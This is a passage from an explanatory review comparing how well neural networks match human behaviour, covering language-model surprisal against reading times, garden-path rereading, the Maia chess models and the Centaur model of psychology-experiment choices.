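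It is also doubtful that the theory explains the left side of the U. It predicts that networks learn worst when their similarity judgements are unrelated to people's, and that learning improves on that side only when the judgements are mostly the reverse of people's. The analysis instead measured distance from the average network, which agrees with people better than chance. Few networks are likely to reverse people's judgements most of the time, for example by judging a dog more similar to a canoe than to a wolf. A simpler explanation is that some networks learn useful features that have little to do with human similarity judgements. The BEiT family of transformers had very low agreement with people throughout and still learned well from few examples.

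Similarity judgements have no correct answers, so the arithmetical claim doesn't apply to these results. But the results are evidence against a simple trade-off, since the networks that agreed most with people also performed best. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high agreement is often sufficient for good performance but not necessary. For the causal claim, this means that a network can do well using either unfamiliar cues or human ones, at least on tasks that people find easy.

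For other tasks, there may be no choice to make between accuracy and agreement with people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where people perform poorly and human representations of the problem help little. They recommend that networks for such tasks match the physical laws involved instead of human judgement. A network that predicts protein folding better than people do probably relies on patterns that people can't see, and there would be no reason to blur its input to make its mistakes more human.

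## Reading, chess and choice

So far, nearly all the evidence on whether accuracy and agreement conflict comes from pictures. Reading, chess and laboratory choices offer a check on it, because large records of human behaviour exist for all three: reading times for each word, millions of online games, and millions of choices in psychology experiments.

### Surprisal and reading times

People read a word faster when the text before it makes the word predictable. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can test whether the words that a model finds improbable are also the ones that slow people down. They first convert the probability into *surprisal*:

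$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the current word and the others are the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits.

A language model doesn't produce reading times, so the comparison needs a second step. Researchers fit a regression that predicts people's reading times from simple properties such as word length, then fit it again with surprisal included. The measure of agreement is the gain in log-likelihood:

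$$\Delta LL = \ln P(\text{times} \mid \text{simple properties, surprisal}) - \ln P(\text{times} \mid \text{simple properties})$$

A larger gain means that surprisal explains reading times better. The gain also grows with the number of recorded times, so gains are comparable only between models tested on the same data set.

Suppose the regression finds that each bit adds 3 milliseconds. A word with 12 bits should then take 30 ms longer than an otherwise similar word with 2 bits. If a better language model gives the first word only 6 bits, the predicted difference shrinks to 12 ms. If people actually take 30 ms longer, the better language model predicts their reading times less accurately.

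Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared surprisal from 17 models with two sets of human reading times. The models came from three families and had between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. In one set, 181 people read ten stories, pressing a key to reveal each word. In the other, an eye tracker followed ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, the smallest model gave the best fit, and the fit worsened with each larger model. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six cases.

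To find out why, they looked for the kinds of words on which the larger models did worst compared with the smaller ones. The gap was largest for names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model assigns "Presley" a probability close to 1, but readers still slow down at names. On these words, the largest model in a family typically assigned more than four times the probability that the smallest did, and its predicted reading times were too short.

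That error led to errors on other words. Larger models have lower surprisal overall, so the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. Words such as "must" and "because" have about the same surprisal in small and large models, so the reading times predicted from the larger models were too long for these words.

The experiments use ordinary texts, and reading with an eye tracker is close to reading at home. Revealing one word per keypress is less natural. Agreement is also a looser standard here than in the picture experiments, because the regression estimates how many milliseconds correspond to each bit of surprisal, so a model's surprisal values only have to rise and fall with the reading times.

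### Why better prediction can fit worse

In earlier studies, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onward, which used larger models and far more training text, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026).

Both results can be true of the same model at different stages of training. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) compared models at many points during training. For most models, the fit to human reading times improved until they had been trained on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then declined. The networks that predicted recordings from monkeys' brains showed a similar rise and fall in fit as their accuracy on ImageNet increased.

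Rare words account for much of the decline. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation* (2024) reports that the link between larger models and poorer fit was strongest for the least frequent words, which models learn to predict late in training and larger models learn to predict better. Memorisation of the test texts does not seem to explain the decline. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) reports little overlap between five collections of reading times and two large sets of training text, and the fit still got worse with size in models trained on text with almost none of that overlap.

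Oh and Linzen trace the problem to two kinds of superhuman memory. The first is memory for training text. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, a language model from 2024, trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Given the start of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, such a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never knew his birthplace or have forgotten it.

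The second is memory of the text being read. A standard language model can look up any earlier word in its input, whereas people forget. When a passage occurs twice in a text, models predict the second occurrence almost perfectly, but people speed up on it much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

Some experiments support this account by changing the model's memory. Models predict reading times better when they see only the last few words or have to give recent words more weight. Limiting long-term memory can also help. A moderate amount of training on physics and biology textbooks helps a model predict how people with expertise in the field read, but too much makes the predictions worse. Oh and Linzen still describe the evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from natural texts in which nobody controlled what the readers knew or had to remember. They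 propose asking readers which facts they know and then timing them as they read sentences about those facts.

### Are readers tracking pairs of words?

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a simpler explanation: reading times depend mainly on short sequences of words. An *n-gram* model estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the words just before it. If "strong" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "tea" follows it 50 times, a two-word model gives "tea" a probability of 0.05 after "strong", or a surprisal of 4.3 bits, regardless of any earlier words.

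Their argument starts from the short time readers spend on each word, usually less than 250 ms, of which they need at least 110 ms to plan the next eye movement. Readers therefore decide to leave a word before they have had time to fit it, and perhaps even the word before it, into the meaning of the whole sentence. A prediction based on the last word or two, however, could be ready in time.

Language models learn these short-range statistics early in training and more complex ones later. Michaelov and Levy followed three families of models through training and compared their surprisal with n-gram surprisal and with reading times from two English collections. The two correlations rose and fell together. For one family and one collection, the agreement between the two curves reached 0.993, using two-word statistics and the time people spent on a word before first leaving it.

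Curves that peak together don't prove that one causes the other, since anything else that peaks at the same point in training would fit as well. Another of their experiments is better evidence. They counted words and word pairs in collections of up to trillions of tokens, and the correlation between these counts and reading times did not fall as the collections grew, whereas large neural models became worse predictors of reading times when trained on more text.

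Chinese readers complicate the story. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text, so that the models differed only in size. They tested them on a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. These are the gains in log-likelihood for the total time that people spent on each word, averaged over the later part of training:

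| Parameters | Novel | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,216 | 365 | 100 |
| 70 million | 2,219 | 488 | 103 |
| 160 million | 2,506 | 508 | 100 |
| 410 million | 2,610 | 396 | 68 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,642 | 396 | 28 |

The largest model was the best predictor for the novel and the worst for the encyclopedia passages. (The columns have different scales because the novel supplied far more reading times.) Most people would consider both ordinary reading, so a researcher who had used only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The criterion of similar situations guards against the same risk for pictures.

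The n-gram explanation accounts for only part of this result. As training went on, the largest model's surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news reports. Its fit to total reading time then fell 24% from its peak on the news reports but only 3% on the novel. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether storytelling explains the difference, because the novel was their only narrative text. They also took their n-gram counts from Wikipedia, which may poorly represent the language of a detective novel.

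A further objection is that researchers have been looking in the wrong part of the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers usually compute surprisal from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) read a prediction directly from each earlier layer in 21 models with 6 to 64 layers. Surprisal from inner layers of the larger models fitted human data at least as well as surprisal from smaller models.

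Different layers suited different measures. For the time people spent on words in the newspaper editorials, layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network gave an average gain of 17.75, against 10.44 for the last fifth. In a slower task, where people chose which of two words could continue a story, the last fifth gave 31.81, against 1.63 for the first fifth.

Picking the best layer after seeing the results favours larger models, because a model with 64 layers has more chances than one with 6 to contain a layer that happens to fit. Averages over groups of layers don't depend on this choice, so the difference between early and late layers is more reliable than the ranking of models by size. Both results suggest that a large model computes something closer to a reader's expectations before it reaches its final prediction, but the prediction itself is still unlike a reader's.

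### When readers go back

Researchers write their own *garden-path* sentences, which mislead the reader at first, because ordinary texts contain few of them. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", the first five words suggest that the hiker came across a dog, but "was" shows that the hiker learned something about it. Adding "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity.

Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people who read garden-path sentences mixed with ordinary ones from news and novels. For each of 409 sets of surprisal values from language models, they fitted the regression to the ordinary sentences only, then used it to predict the extra difficulty of the garden-path sentences. A model could therefore succeed only if the relation between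 surprisal and reading was the same for both kinds of sentence.

The table compares the human effects with the best prediction from any model, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence. The deciding word is the one that resolves the ambiguity.

| Effect of the ambiguity | People, deciding word | Models | People, next word | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time when the reader then moves on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
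| Increase in how often readers look back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time including rereading, when they look back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal explained nearly all of the slowdown in readers who carried on, but almost none of the rereading. When people looked back, ordinary words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits took an average of 802 ms, including the rereading, while words with the same surprisal in garden-path sentences took 1,840 ms. A steeper conversion from bits to milliseconds can't explain this difference, because any rule based on surprisal alone would give the same time for both.

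The gap is also too large for small errors in the model's probabilities to explain. Even with the most generous estimate of how much each bit of surprisal contributes, matching the low end of the human effect at the next word would take an extra 34 bits, making the word about 17 billion times less probable than in the unambiguous sentence. Timkey and colleagues conclude that rereading reflects the work of noticing and repairing a mistake, which next-word prediction doesn't include.

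Larger models and longer training again made the match worse. Two models with limited memory, which forget part of the sentence as people do, did no better on rereading than the others. The human-like memory that Oh and Linzen recommend may therefore improve the match for forward reading but not for rereading. None of the models in this study had more than 12 billion parameters, so the largest systems of 2026 remain untested, but the trend with size gives little reason to expect them to do better.

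For reading, the empirical form of the trade-off holds in many cases, though the Chinese novel is one exception. A limited causal form also has fair support, because part of the larger models' advantage comes from facts and exact memories that readers lack.

### Maia and the moves people play

Stockfish and Leela, two of the strongest chess programs, choose moves to win. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a program called Maia to choose the move that a person would play. The training games came from Lichess, a free website that rates players by their results. Maia consists of nine networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. According to the textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), each network learned from about 12 million games between players in the same rating range.

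*Move-matching accuracy* is the share of positions in which the program chooses the move the person played. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to over 52%. The lowest figure came from using the network trained on players rated 1900 to predict the moves of players rated 1100, and even this equalled the best result of any version of Stockfish or Leela at any level. For players rated 1100, according to the textbook, Maia's accuracy is more than 50% and Stockfish's is about 35%.

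These scores are hard to judge without a human ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given how much players vary. If 50% of players with the same rating would move a knight in a certain position, 30% a bishop and 20% a pawn, a program that knows nothing else about them can be right at most 50% of the time, by always predicting the knight. An overall accuracy of 52% might be close to the limit or well short of it, depending on how often players of the same rating choose different moves.

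Chess gives an unusually clear test of whether playing better means playing less like a person. Strong programs use *tree search*, working through possible replies and the replies to those. McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small amount of search to Maia without changing the network. Search is important for strong play, but adding it made Maia worse at predicting human moves. Like the experiment in which blurring brought a network closer to people, this comparison changes one thing in one system.

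The conflict is weaker among stronger players. They find the best move more often, so a program that always plays it matches them more often too. At higher ratings, Maia's lead over the two engines shrank to about five percentage points.

A program can imitate individual moves well without playing like the people it imitates. *Neural Networks for Chess* reports that the network trained on players rated around 1100 later had a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. If the program plays the move it considers most probable, one likely reason is that weak players make different mistakes from one another. Suppose 40% of them find the right move in a position and the other 60% are spread over six different blunders. The right move is then the most common one, so the program plays it even though most of the players blunder. Like the model that missed only the picture both people missed, the program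 makes too few personal errors to pass for one of the players.

### Which player?

Researchers can usually treat adults with normal sight as interchangeable when the task involves pictures, but chess players' choices vary too much with skill. Suppose 60% of beginners take a pawn that is a trap, and only 10% of strong players do. If the two groups are the same size, a model of the average player takes it 35% of the time, which is wrong for both. A teaching program has to predict what beginners do in order to warn them, and a sparring partner for a strong player has to avoid the trap as often as a strong player would.

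Nine networks are a crude solution because each covers only one level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) picks the network closest to the player's rating, so the 1500 network predicts the moves of someone rated 1480. But because the networks were trained separately, their predictions may not change sensibly from one level to the next. For example, they might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 will see a threat but players rated 1400 will miss it.

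The successor, *Maia-2* (2024), replaces the nine networks with one model that covers all skill levels. Its developers test how often it predicts the player's move and how coherent its predictions are across levels. One test set contains 450,000 positions that Stockfish has evaluated, so they can measure how good the predicted moves are. Another covers games between players of different strengths, since people may play differently against a much stronger opponent.

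Besides choosing moves, chess players decide how long to think and when to resign. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduces Allie, a program that learns all three from human games. Its developers knew of no earlier program that modelled thinking time or resignation. Ma and Peters had recommended reaction times as a test of whether a network behaves like a person, and thinking time in chess is a kind of reaction time that can be recorded outside a laboratory.

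Online chess is the most natural of the three tasks because the players chose to play, cared about the result and didn't know that a network would learn from their games. But they only represent people who play chess online, and a network that predicts their fast games may not predict slow tournament games.

### Centaur and choices in experiments

Maia covers one game, but in *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did. The researchers also report success with new cover stories,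 altered task structures and kinds of task missing from the training data.

The score in such tests is the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a critical analysis from 2026, reports that Centaur scores 0.51 on the *two-step task*, which means it typically assigns a probability of 0.60 to the person's choice.

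In the two-step task, a player's first choice usually leads to one of two situations but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. Suppose option A usually leads to situation X, but this time it leads to Y, where the player wins. A simple learner repeats A because it led to a reward, while a planner switches to B because B usually leads to Y. Some people mostly plan, some mostly repeat rewarded choices, and others mix the two.

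When Centaur played the task by itself, its simulated players fell into the same groups in similar proportions. This is a stronger result than the score of 0.51 because the simulated players matched the spread between individuals as well as the average. Centaur also copied the strategy of repeating, which earns less. The extra training made the model more human-like without reducing its scores on mathematical tests.

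Planners are defined by working out where a first choice will lead, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for doing this. This is a good objection to treating Centaur as an explanation of planning, but it doesn't count against the claim that Centaur behaves like the participants.

A more serious worry for the behavioural claim is that people's choices contain regularities that have little to do with the task. In the prediction test, a model is given a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. If people repeated their previous choice 80% of the time (a figure invented for illustration), a model that based its predictions on this pattern alone would score 0.50, slightly better than Centaur's 0.51 on the two-step task (lower is better). A new cover story wouldn't reveal that the model relied only on repetition, because people would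 go on repeating themselves whether the story was about spaceships or shops.

Changing the instructions is a better test if the new ones call for different behaviour. A person asked to lose as many points as possible will start avoiding the option that earns points. A model that follows the instructions should do the same, while one that relies on regularities in past answers will keep choosing as people usually do. Tests with altered task structures and new domains help somewhat, but success on them separates the two explanations only if the usual answer is now wrong.

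Centaur's tasks are also the least natural of the three cases. Most people never face a two-step task outside a laboratory, and Centaur receives every experiment as text. People who read the footbridge problem as text chose very differently from those who faced it in virtual reality, so a model trained on written descriptions could match the first group's choices and still predict the second group's poorly.
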